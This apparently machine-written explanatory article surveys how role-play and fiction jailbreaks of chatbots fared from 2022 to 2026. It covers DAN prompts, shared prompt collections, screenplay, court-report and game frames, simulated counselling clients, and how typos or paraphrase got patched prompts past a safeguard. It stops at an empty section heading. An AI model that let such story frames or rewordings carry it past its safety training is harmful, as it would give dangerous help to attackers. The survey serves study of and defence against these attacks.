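# How vulnerability to role-play and fiction jailbreaks changed across model generations

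## What role-play jailbreaks are and how their success is measured

A role-play jailbreak is a prompt that puts a harmful request inside a character, a story or a game, so that an AI chatbot answers something it would refuse if asked directly. People began sharing such prompts on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), told ChatGPT to play another AI that had no rules. Prompts like DAN hardly work on the leading models of 2026, but newly written stories and characters still sometimes do. Their measured success rate depends partly on how the tester counts successes.

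### Safety training and why a story can get round it

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. In pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text, from which it learns languages, facts and programming, as well as the conventions of novels, film scripts and tabletop games. They then train it to follow instructions and, through safety training, to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Typically, people or other AI models compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company also draws on this text in training them.

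Safety training changes what a model is likely to write, but it doesn't add a rule that checks each request against a list, so wording that shifts the likelihoods back can undo the effect. A jailbreak is an input that does this and gets the model to give harmful help it would refuse if the user asked plainly.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and researchers still use both. One is competing objectives. Models are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Wei et al. argued that DAN did this in two ways. Its dense instructions for playing the character exploited the training to follow instructions. It also required answers to open with the character's name, which exploited pretraining, since a refusal is unlikely to follow an opening in character.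 *Jailbroken* tested the importance of openings on a simpler attack that dictated the first words of the reply. When a bare greeting replaced those words, GPT-4 no longer produced the harmful answers.

Their other reason was mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training, so a model can competently handle some kinds that it was never trained to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this weakness to safety training using relatively little data and tending to overfit to the patterns in it. Wei and colleagues treated DAN as a case of competing objectives, but an unusual story could plausibly work through either mechanism. A model may have learned to refuse a request in a familiar prompt but not the same request in an unfamiliar plot.

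Fiction also poses a difficulty that secret codes do not, because novelists often ask for scenes about murderers and swindlers, and a model that refused all such requests would be a poor writing tool. Developers therefore can't train a model to refuse requests just because they are framed as fiction. They have to teach it to distinguish a scene in which a crime happens from one that would work as instructions for the crime, which is often hard for a human editor to do.

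### Four kinds of fictional frame

The fictional frame is the character, story, script or game the user places around a request. X stands for one unspecified harmful request.

In an alter-ego prompt, such as DAN, the user tells the model that it is now a different AI with no restrictions and asks that AI for X. With an assigned human character, the user asks the model to play a person for whom X would be everyday knowledge, such as a criminal or an unscrupulous expert, and then asks that person for X.

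In a story or script, the model writes characters rather than playing one. The user asks for a scene in which one character explains X to another, so the harmful content appears as dialogue or description. In a game, the user sets rules, roles and turns so that the next move requires X.

Alter-ego prompts are fairly easy for a defence to recognise because they have to mention the rules in order to tell the model to ignore them. A story can be harder to recognise because it doesn't have to mention the rules at all.

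Researchers classify these attacks slightly differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) treats alter egos and human characters as two sub-types of role play, and stories as a separate category. It puts games in the same category as innocent-looking pretexts such as academic research. The taxonomy is based partly on a contest in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. Role play, fiction and such pretexts appeared in 696 of the 1,364 conversations, more than any other family of attack. When students combined several techniques, they used role play most often, 331 times, and 240 of those used an AI alter ego.

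Real prompts often mix these kinds of role-play and also use techniques from other jailbreak families. Giarrusso and colleagues describe DAN as a fictional frame combined with goal-conflict techniques, a family that includes telling the model not to refuse.

Fictional frames are written in ordinary prose, so anyone who can write a short story can write one. Two other kinds of jailbreak work differently. Encoding attacks disguise the request, for instance by writing it in Base64, which represents data as a string of letters and digits. The model can decode the string, but its safety training probably contained few requests in that form. Machine-found trigger text consists of short strings that a search program has found to cause harmful answers, and it can look random to a human reader.

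Role-play jailbreaks are harder to separate from persuasive attacks, which give the model reasons to help, such as a claim of professional authority. Some studies count role-play and hypothetical scenarios as persuasive strategies, so a published success rate for "persuasion" may include many fiction-based prompts, in unknown proportion.

### Fixed templates and adaptive attacks

The same frame can be a weak attack or a strong one depending on how the attacker uses it. A fixed template is a jailbreak text that people reuse, changing only the harmful request. DAN spread in this form. In an adaptive attack, the attacker rewrites the prompt after seeing the model's replies. A person can do this by hand, trying a different plot after a refusal. Researchers automate it by having a second model read each refusal and write the next attempt.

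There is a middle case, in which the attacker writes a fresh frame for every request but never sees a reply. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran all three against Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful requests and an uncensored open model as the attacker. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how far apart they lie:

- Six fixed transformations, among them encodings and a DAN-style role-play, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%.
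- A single persuasive rewrite of each request, with no feedback, succeeded in 3.00% of attempts.
- An adaptive search, which developed promising rewrites and dropped weak ones, reached 8.52%.

None of the three figures measures fiction alone, because the fixed set combines role-play with encodings and the persuasive rewrites combine it with appeals to authority. Even so, the figures make it hard to call a model robust just because it resists old templates.

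Testers also look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. Each study sets its own threshold for "most". Developers worry more about these than about jailbreaks that work only on isolated requests, because whoever finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it for many harmful questions.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as harmful compliance:

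attack success rate = (attempts the judge counts as harmful compliance ÷ all attempts) × 100%

Suppose a tester places each of 50 harmful requests in four different stories, for a total of 200 attempts. If the judge counts 12 replies as harmful compliance, the attack success rate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. If those 12 replies belong to 10 different requests, then 10 of the 50 requests, or 20%, succeeded at least once. The 20% figure is more relevant to an attacker who is willing to try all four stories.

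The judge is the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful compliance. If a stricter judge accepted only 5 of the 12 replies in the example, the success rate would fall to 2.5% even though the model hadn't changed. Real judges differ by this much or more. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer to the harmful request as compliance, regardless of its accuracy or quality. Franco used a panel of five models from five companies and required four to agree. For Opus 4.8, with the persuasive rewrites and the adaptive search pooled, that rule gave a success rate of 5.76%. Requiring only one vote gave 10.39%, and requiring all five gave 1.37%.

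Judges can also mistake a harmful reply for a refusal if they read only its opening lines. Franco read a random sample of replies from a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, that all five judges had marked as harmful. Roughly a fifth of them opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then gave the harmful content anyway, in one case by listing manipulation tactics as things "to recognise".

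Developers sometimes publish a refusal rate instead. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Subtracting a refusal rate from 100% doesn't give the attack success rate, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless or harmless answer.

A success rate also needs a baseline, because a model might have answered some of the harmful requests without the role-play or fictional frame. In the Sapienza contest, 7 of 110 conversations (6.4%) succeeded with no technique, compared with 105 of 696 (15.1%) that used role-play or fiction. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who catalogued 116 jailbreak attacks, therefore measure refusal of plain harmful requests separately from resistance to jailbreaks. They report that a model that reliably refuses plain requests does not necessarily resist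 jailbreaks well.

All these choices vary from study to study, which makes success rates from different papers risky to compare.

### The model and the system around it

Chatbot users rarely interact with the model alone, because most large developers add outside filters, meaning separate classifiers or monitors that screen a model's inputs, reasoning or outputs. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layered, with refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers and offline detection. A fictional frame might get past the trained refusals only for a filter to catch the answer, so a failed jailbreak doesn't always mean the safety training worked.

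Filters can also change which model replies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many queries about cybersecurity and biology automatically go to less capable models when the safeguards flag them. For most uses of Claude, a flagged cybersecurity query goes to Opus 4.8. A tester who sends Fable 5.2 a story about hacking may therefore measure an older model without noticing.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products, as reported that day in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5, for the public, has a set of safeguards, and Mythos 5, for selected customers, has some of those safeguards lifted. Franco tested the Claude models through a programming interface without reproducing the full set of production safeguards, and expects that the full set would lower the success rates further.

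### Model versions from 2022 to 2026

A model version is any separately released model, including dated snapshots and point releases. A generation is a major step in a developer's series, such as GPT-4 to GPT-5. The distinction matters because safety training can change between versions with similar or identical names. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded version under the same name that October.

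The table gives release dates for the main OpenAI and Anthropic versions. The dates for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 are the announcement dates that Wei and colleagues record, and the date for GPT-6 Astra matches OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT (30 November) | |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (1 March), GPT-4 (14 March) | Claude v1.3 (18 April), Claude 2 (11 July) |
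| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1 (December) | Claude 3 Opus (4 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June, upgraded 22 October) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 (June), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) |

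In the names of OpenAI's recent models, the word after the version number marks a capability tier. Luna is the lowest, followed by Terra, Sol and Astra, so GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ in tier as well as generation.

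## DAN prompts and how they stopped working, 2022 to 2023

The first DAN prompt appeared on Reddit in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced it to a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker. He had been reading a forum where users shared ways to make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". According to Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, he spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt, and he meant DAN to be neutral, unlike the deliberately "evil" characters other users were making. But Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, a community record, credits a different Reddit user with the first guide, which it dates to 15 December.

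Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. ChatGPT would accept the character but still refuse particular questions, including some about covid-19. Users reworded the prompt by trial and error until it worked again, then posted the result under a new number. DAN 2.0 came out on 16 December, DAN 3.0 on 9 January and DAN 5.0 on 4 February. Some users noticed that certain words in the prompt seemed to make ChatGPT drop the character, and Walker told The Washington Post that at one point asking the model to "pretend" stopped being enough.

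DAN 5.0 added a points game to the alter ego. The model started with a set number of points, lost some whenever it broke character, and would supposedly cease to exist at zero. The threat was empty, but many users reported that it worked. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, attributed the effect to next-word prediction. A death threat is likely to be followed by a frightened, obedient answer. This makes the prompt an example of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues later described.

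On 7 February, three days after DAN 5.0, users posted DAN 6.0 and a "Simple DAN". Vice described something like an arms race. When its reporters tried the method, ChatGPT agreed to play DAN but declined to say the worst word DAN knew, because it avoided excessively harmful behaviour "even as DAN". Users began to wonder whether OpenAI was training the model against the name itself. OpenAI declined to comment, but Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had said in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model weekly. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI was patching each version in turn, as users believed, but nobody outside the company could confirm it. ChatGPT's replies also vary from one attempt to the next, so a few failures posted on Reddit are weak evidence that anything had changed.

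These accounts also used a loose standard for success. In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell lists the creator's evidence that the prompt worked, which included an endorsement of violence and discrimination but also a claim that the Earth looks purple from space. The same person later wrote DAN Heavy, which could play a Russian hacker, but Pero reported in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* that the "malware" it produced was nonsense. A judge looking for usable harmful help would have rejected much of this. Many of the prompts' makers weren't seeking such help and told reporters they did it for fun, for popularity on the forum, or because they thought OpenAI's restrictions went too far.

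### Jailbreak Chat and the first counts

In early 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where people could submit jailbreak prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Metz (2023) described a jailbreak prompt that cast the model as the user's evil confidant. The prompt got lock-picking instructions from the original ChatGPT model but appeared to work only occasionally on GPT-4, which had come out the month before the article. OpenAI said that GPT-4 had stronger restrictions than earlier models. It also said that it learned from how people used its models, though it might warn, suspend or ban anyone who kept submitting prohibited requests.

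In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) took 78 prompts from Albert's site and combined each with 40 questions, five from each of eight areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They sent every combination five times to each of two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries, and judged the replies by hand. All but two of the prompts used some form of pretending.

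Four of the prompts were versions of DAN. In 200 attempts each, DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0 every time. Each total includes 50 successes on questions about political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, two of the eight areas. Both were on OpenAI's list, but the models answered every question about them whichever prompt came with it, so the total overstates how well DAN 5.0 worked. On the other 150 attempts, it succeeded 43 times, or 29%.

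Liu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had gradually recognised the older versions and started to block them. That is probably part of the explanation, since DAN 5.0 had seemed to work well for many people in February. But the researchers tested all four versions in the same experiment, so their figures can't show how much of the difference arose because OpenAI had patched DAN 5.0 and how much because its successors were better written. To separate the two, they would have had to test DAN 5.0 on the February model as well, and OpenAI was replacing that model every few weeks.

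GPT-4 resisted the 78 prompts better than GPT-3.5 did. Across all eight areas, the prompts succeeded in 87.2% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. (One sentence in the paper gives 87.2% as GPT-4's rate, but the paper's tables list it for GPT-3.5.) Without the two unrestricted areas, the rates were 82.9% and 66.1%. The gap was widest for harmful content, a category that includes hate and harassment, where the success rate fell from 73.4% to 45.2%.

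Without a jailbreak, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered only 8 of 150 attempts in the six restricted areas, about 5%. Prompts that anyone could copy from a website raised that rate to about two in three. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 may also be partly due to the prompts, because people had probably written most of them for the older model.

### A year of shared prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled a much larger collection of 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. The prompts dated from December 2022 to December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, based mostly on labels from the platforms' users. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

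The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. They were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months in which OpenAI released major updates to ChatGPT. Users may have been adding material to get past new defences, although Shen and colleagues found no significant relation between a prompt's length and its success. When they mapped the prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for games and role-play, so they would be hard to filter out by subject.

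An algorithm then sorted the 1,405 jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similarly worded prompts, called "communities". It linked two prompts if relatively few character changes would turn one into the other. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters circulated for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger ones. The original DAN and its near copies formed one of the 11 large clusters. Prompts in another put the model in a fictional world, and those in a third introduced two characters, one of whom always contradicted the other's respectable answers. The DAN cluster was the earliest and spread most widely. It stopped spreading after October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suggest the reason was continued patching by companies such as OpenAI.

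The total of 1,405 is a poor measure of how many working methods existed. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 prompts from the same project's data, mostly by hand, and confirmed only about 900 as general-purpose jailbreaks. Many of the rest were long role-play scenarios written to elicit explicit content, with no place to insert a different harmful request.

Piet and colleagues also tracked the popularity of individual prompts, using 188 archived copies of Jailbreak Chat from February to December 2023. Nobody had recorded how often people used each prompt, so they estimated it from the votes. In their model, novices chose prompts in proportion to total net votes, and experienced users chose in proportion to how fast the votes were rising. One prompt after another gained a large share of the simulated use and then lost share to others. On 9 June 2023 the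 most popular was Dev Mode v2, an alter-ego prompt built around a supposed developer mode.

The series tracks attention rather than success, so a prompt could lose its share because it had stopped working or because a newer one had caught people's interest. Shen and colleagues report that Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, so the later months may mostly record votes moving among prompts already on the site.

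### The same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three snapshots of GPT-3.5, dated 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023, to see whether they had stopped working.

The researchers chose five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters, 55 in all. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each of 13 areas that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and the researchers checked that the questions were relevant. They put every question to the model five times with every prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question rather than describing the topic in general terms. ChatGLM, a small open language model, judged the replies and agreed with human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400. The researchers also tested 129 prompts from the smaller clusters.

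The success rates in the table are fractions of 1, so 0.685 means 68.5%. "Best" is the rate for the most successful prompt.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | No jailbreak prompt | 55 prompts, large clusters: average | Best of the 55 | 129 prompts, small clusters: average | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
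| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The rate without a jailbreak looks high because the 13 areas included legal advice, financial advice and political lobbying, which the model usually discussed freely. In March it answered 97% of the plain questions about lobbying but fewer than 1% of those about fraud. The jailbreak prompts made the most difference where the model normally refused. For instance, they raised the rate on illegal activity from 5.3% to 51.7%.

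Success rates changed very little between the March and June snapshots, but in November 39 of the 55 prompts from the large clusters (71%) fell below 10%, including those that had worked best on the earlier snapshots. Three prompts from the small clusters still succeeded more than 80% of the time, two of them from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website.

This drop took place within a single generation, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had already been out for eight months, and the same 55 prompts had an average success rate of 0.685 against it, identical to their rate against the March version of GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found an advantage for GPT-4, possibly because the two teams used different prompts, questions and judges. At least on these 55 prompts, the move to GPT-4 made far less difference than the November 2023 update to GPT-3.5.

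The answer rate in the column without a jailbreak hardly changed. By November, a question inside one of the 55 prompts got an answer about a quarter as often as the same question asked plainly. If OpenAI had mainly taught the model to recognise harmful requests better, refusals of the plain questions should have risen too. This inference is uncertain because many of the plain questions that got answers were about law, money or politics, which OpenAI may never have tried to block. Still, the pattern suggests that the jailbreak prompts themselves were triggering refusals.

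### What the new safeguard reacted to

In the first of two further tests on the November snapshot, Shen and colleagues took prompts that no longer worked and replaced the harmful question with a harmless one, such as 1 + 1. The model still refused, so the surrounding text must have triggered the refusal.

The researchers then reworded the prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, having a language model paraphrase them, or adding random typing errors. These changes affected the spelling and phrasing but not the story or the character. For the most successful prompt, typing errors in 1%, 5% and 10% of the words raised the success rate from 0.477 to 0.517, 0.778 and 0.857, respectively. Paraphrasing raised it to 0.687 or 0.714, depending on the instructions, and translation to 0.600. On average, fewer than ten rewordings were enough to beat a prompt's original success rate.

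The average over all 55 prompts changed less dramatically. It rose from 0.103 to 0.269 with 1% of the words changed and to 0.388 with 5%, the highest figure for any method. With 10% it fell back to 0.279, probably because so many errors damaged the prompt as well as disguising it. The safeguard apparently detected wording similar to the known prompts, and did so less reliably as the similarity weakened. If it had required an exact match to a list of banned texts, it would have missed every altered prompt, and the average should have returned to about June's 0.671. Even at its highest, the average regained only about half of the drop since June.

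At least two mechanisms could explain this pattern. OpenAI could have placed a classifier trained on known jailbreaks in front of the model to catch similar prompts. Or it could have added the prompts to the model's safety training, and the model could have learned to refuse almost any request framed that way. Shen and colleagues lean towards a separate classifier, but OpenAI did not disclose what it had done, and the mechanism can't be identified from refusals alone. It is also unclear how much of the remaining resistance came from the safeguard and how much from the rewording making the prompts less effective. Running the reworded prompts on the June snapshot would have helped separate these two effects, but Shen and colleagues report no such run.

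Whichever mechanism it was, people who copied old prompts would have noticed that they stopped working. Digital Trends' *What is a DAN prompt for ChatGPT?*, an undated guide, could find no DAN prompt that still worked. Some seemed to, but they only made ChatGPT rude. DAN-style prompts have stayed weak since, including on the Claude models that Franco tested in 2026. The rewording results are a reason not to read too much into that, because in November 2023 misspelling a few words could make a failed prompt succeed with its plot unchanged.

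### Filters outside the model

Developers could already add external filters to a model in 2023, but these did little against the same prompts. Shen and colleagues tested three filters with GPT-3.5, where the prompts' average success rate was 0.685 without them. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which checked replies for content such as violence, hate and sexual material, lowered that rate by 0.091. A moderation model from OpenChatKit, which read both the question and the reply, lowered it by 0.030. Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails toolkit, which used a second language model to check the incoming question, lowered it by 0.019.

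OpenAI's filter did much better against the most successful prompt, cutting its success rate by 0.431. Surprisingly, it made its largest cuts on health, legal and financial questions, which are not its main focus. Several popular jailbreaks told the character to swear and insult people, so the filter may have been flagging replies more for their tone than for their advice. Shen and colleagues attribute the weak overall results to the training data, since a classifier can only detect the kinds of harm its examples covered.

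A filter trained on jailbreak prompts can do far better, at least for a while. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their 2023 data and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as users moved on to new prompts. When they retrained it every week, using its own classifications as labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand, whereas the version that was never updated caught 95.8%. Retraining worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's new prompts looked much like the previous week's.

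The filter did badly against unfamiliar kinds of attack. When Piet and colleagues tried two methods that generate jailbreak text by computer search, neither of which appeared in the training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had drawn harmful replies. They also assumed that attackers wouldn't know about the filter or write prompts to get round it, though Reddit users had been rewriting DAN to get round ChatGPT's refusals since its first week.

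## Multi-character stories, scripts and games, 2024 to 2026

As DAN faded, other fictional frames kept working. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* compared several kinds of attack on 17 chatbot products, with results as of 10 November 2024. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. Its researchers prepared five prompts for each kind of attack, sent each prompt to each product five times per harmful goal, and judged the replies by hand, for a total of 425 attempts per attack and goal. Depending on the goal, DAN prompts succeeded in 7.5% to 9.2% of attempts, prompts that gave the model some other character in 48.5% to 69.9%, and stories in 52.1% to 73.9%. Stories sent as a single message also succeeded more often than two attacks that used several messages, which averaged 43.2% and 45.9%.

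Five prompts are a small sample, and one strong prompt could raise the rate for its whole category. Unit 42 also withheld the products' names, so readers can't match the rates to model versions. But the gap between DAN and the other two is too wide for the choice of prompts alone to explain. Unit 42 took its techniques from published research, so developers could have trained against all of them. Unit 42 suspects that developers had targeted DAN in particular.

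### From a rule-free character to a whole scene

DAN used a single character and declared that the rules didn't apply to it. Many role-play and fiction jailbreaks reported from 2024 onwards drop that declaration and give the harmful content a purpose in the scenario, because a character has to say it or a document has to contain it.

0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, keeps records of such frames. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Hostage Screenplay" Tactic* describes a script with expert characters and increasingly coercive dialogue, in which models treated forbidden instructions as something the plot required. In *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Forensic Court Blueprint Persona" Tactic*, the model plays an investigator drafting a crime report for a court, and the report's factual style leads it to explain how to commit the crime. According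 to 0DIN, each frame worked on several models, but only its customers can see the full prompts, so the claims are hard for anyone else to check.

Games changed in a similar way. In DAN 5.0, the model lost points for leaving its character, whereas in later frames the game is the reason for the harmful content, for instance because a designer wants a realistic component. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, 2025) tested a small model trained to write screenplays, novel excerpts, game-design documents and similar frames. These got harmful answers to 81% of 200 requests from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, against 1.5% for plain requests. The frames' success rates on other models were 79.5% for Llama 3, 66.5% for GPT-4 and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacking model was trained on examples that had worked on GPT-OSS-20B, so the other three rates better indicate how well such frames work on models it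 wasn't trained against.

Some fiction jailbreaks have the model analyse a story instead of writing one. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) tested 26 models with 40 hand-written cyberpunk tales, each with a harmful request embedded in the plot. The models had to analyse each tale using the folklorist Vladimir Propp's scheme, which describes stories as sequences of standard plot functions. Models reconstructed the harmful procedure as part of this analysis.

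None of these elements was new. The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 already included fictional worlds and pairs of contrasting characters. People still use alter egos, which made up most of the role-play that the Sapienza students combined with other techniques. The evidence for a change in which frames people use is also selective, because reports that an old prompt still fails don't earn bounties or headlines. The change in which frames work on leading products is clearer.

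### Why a scene is harder to recognise than a known text

The safeguard that OpenAI added to GPT-3.5 in November 2023 apparently reacted to wording that resembled known prompts. Stories are much harder for such a safeguard to detect, because the writer can change the setting, names and genre for every request, and the result may look like thousands of legitimate requests for fiction.

Users can also spread the harmful content over several characters or messages, none of which looks like a request for it. A filter that checks one message at a time may then miss it, and one that checks the whole conversation has to predict where the plot is heading before the model writes the harmful passage.

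Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 successful jailbreak conversations in the Sapienza contest and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 60 of them (65.9%), or 71 (78.0%) when its instructions included the researchers' list of techniques. It missed the same 18 conversations with and without the list. The researchers had excluded tasks such as getting a model to reveal a secret word, but they hadn't selected the conversations for fiction, so some of the misses may involve other techniques. Because all 91 conversations were real attacks, the test couldn't measure how many innocent ones GPT-5 would have flagged.

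### Role-play compared with other attacks

The contest also gives a rough idea of whether role-play works better than other techniques. Each student had a two-hour session with Minerva-7B, and the conversations averaged about three adversarial messages. The nine tasks ranged from obtaining harmful information to making the model reveal a secret word, so a success wasn't always harmful. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled the techniques by hand.

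Attacks succeeded in 15.1% of the 696 conversations that used role-play, fiction or a related pretext, and in 12.0% of the other 668. The difference could be due to chance. The students' heavy use of role-play is therefore better evidence of how easily it comes to mind than of how well it works. Attacks that planted false premises or escalated gradually did slightly better, at 17.2%, and encoding did worst, at 9.4%.

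DAN succeeded in 7 of its 22 conversations (31.8%), several times the rate that Unit 42 found on commercial products in 2024. The sample is tiny and the tasks differed, but differences in training may also help explain the gap. DAN became less effective on models whose developers had worked against it, and a small university model may never have been trained to resist it.

*JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) made a much larger comparison, testing whether nine models would write fake news. GPT-5 wrote about 300,000 instructions for distorting real articles from 34 regions, in 22 languages, and a tenth of these instructions formed the test set. The researchers then added one of five attacks to each instruction. The role-play attack was a single sentence that cast the model as some kind of manipulator, such as a propagandist. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 judged the replies, and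 any reply that didn't refuse counted as a successful attack.

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for the three closed models.

| Model | No attack | Role-play | Order to ignore earlier instructions | Academic pretext | Request phrased as a prohibition | Unrelated news added first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.2 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 71.7 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49.8 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 77.1 | 78.7 |
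| Claude 4 | 47.3 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 78.0 |

Of the five attacks, role-play ranked second on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 and third on Claude 4, but all five were within about seven points of each other on each model. Adding a block of unrelated news worked about as well as adding a character, so the character itself may have contributed little, and almost any addition to the prompt might have had a similar effect. On the six open models, role-play succeeded in 83.9% to 90.7% of attempts, although for two of them the paper's overall and per-attack figures disagree by about ten points.

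About half of the plain instructions also succeeded, even though they asked for fabricated details. When Kaneko and colleagues added a sentence that openly called the task fake news, the three closed models complied only 10% to 13% of the time. Refusal seems to have depended heavily on whether the request named the harm. Role-play didn't make the articles more harmful, either. On a scale from 0 to 4, the judges rated the harmfulness of GPT-5's articles at an average of 2.7 with role-play and 2.9 with no attack.

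These results may not carry over to more dangerous subjects. A false news story is much closer to ordinary creative writing than instructions for a weapon are, and a one-sentence character provides very little fictional framing. The benchmark is best read as a test of how much a persona adds when a model is already likely to comply.

### Simulated counselling clients

In *Do No Harm*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a far more elaborate character, played by the attacker. An AI model poses as a distressed client in psychological counselling and tries to get harmful validation or advice from the target. The target usually has no sign that the client is invented, so the study measures resistance to sustained pretence rather than to requests openly framed as fiction.

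The attacker was a version of Llama 3.3 with its refusals removed. It built each client from public datasets of counselling dialogues, none of which were transcripts of actual therapy. A second model scored the target's replies, and the attacker used those scores to change tactics during the conversation. Xu and colleagues used two judges. GPT-4o-mini counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. GPT-4o looked for four failures: harmful content, fulfilment of the hidden request, posing as a clinician, and empathy so strong that it endorsed harmful behaviour.

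The first judge rated the attack successful in 74% of conversations with GPT-5.1, and the second, GPT-4o, in 71%. The best of four rival multi-message attacks reached 59% and 44%. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 70 conversations per model. That is too few to tell whether GPT-5.1 resisted the attack better or worse than GPT-3.5, for which GPT-4o's figure was 79%.

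Some of these successes wouldn't count as jailbreaks in most studies. In 31% of the successful conversations with GPT-5.1, the only faults were excessive empathy or posing as a clinician. GPT-5.1 gave harmful content or fulfilled the hidden request in about 49% of all conversations, which is still a high rate for a model released in November 2025. Three people with clinical psychology backgrounds checked 48 replies from across the study, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's on 87.5% of them.

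Xu and colleagues also tested the attack with parts removed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 89% to 36% without the realistic client and to 55% without the adaptive choice of tactics. On Crispers-7B, a model tuned for counselling, the rate fell from 81% to 26% and 47% respectively. On these two models, the realistic client contributed more than the ability to learn from refusals.

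The simulated clients wrote like real ones, so a filter that flags unnatural text caught none of them. SelfDefend, which uses a second model to examine the user's intent, lowered the attack's success rates by only 5 to 18 percentage points across the eight models.

### Security researchers' reports in 2025

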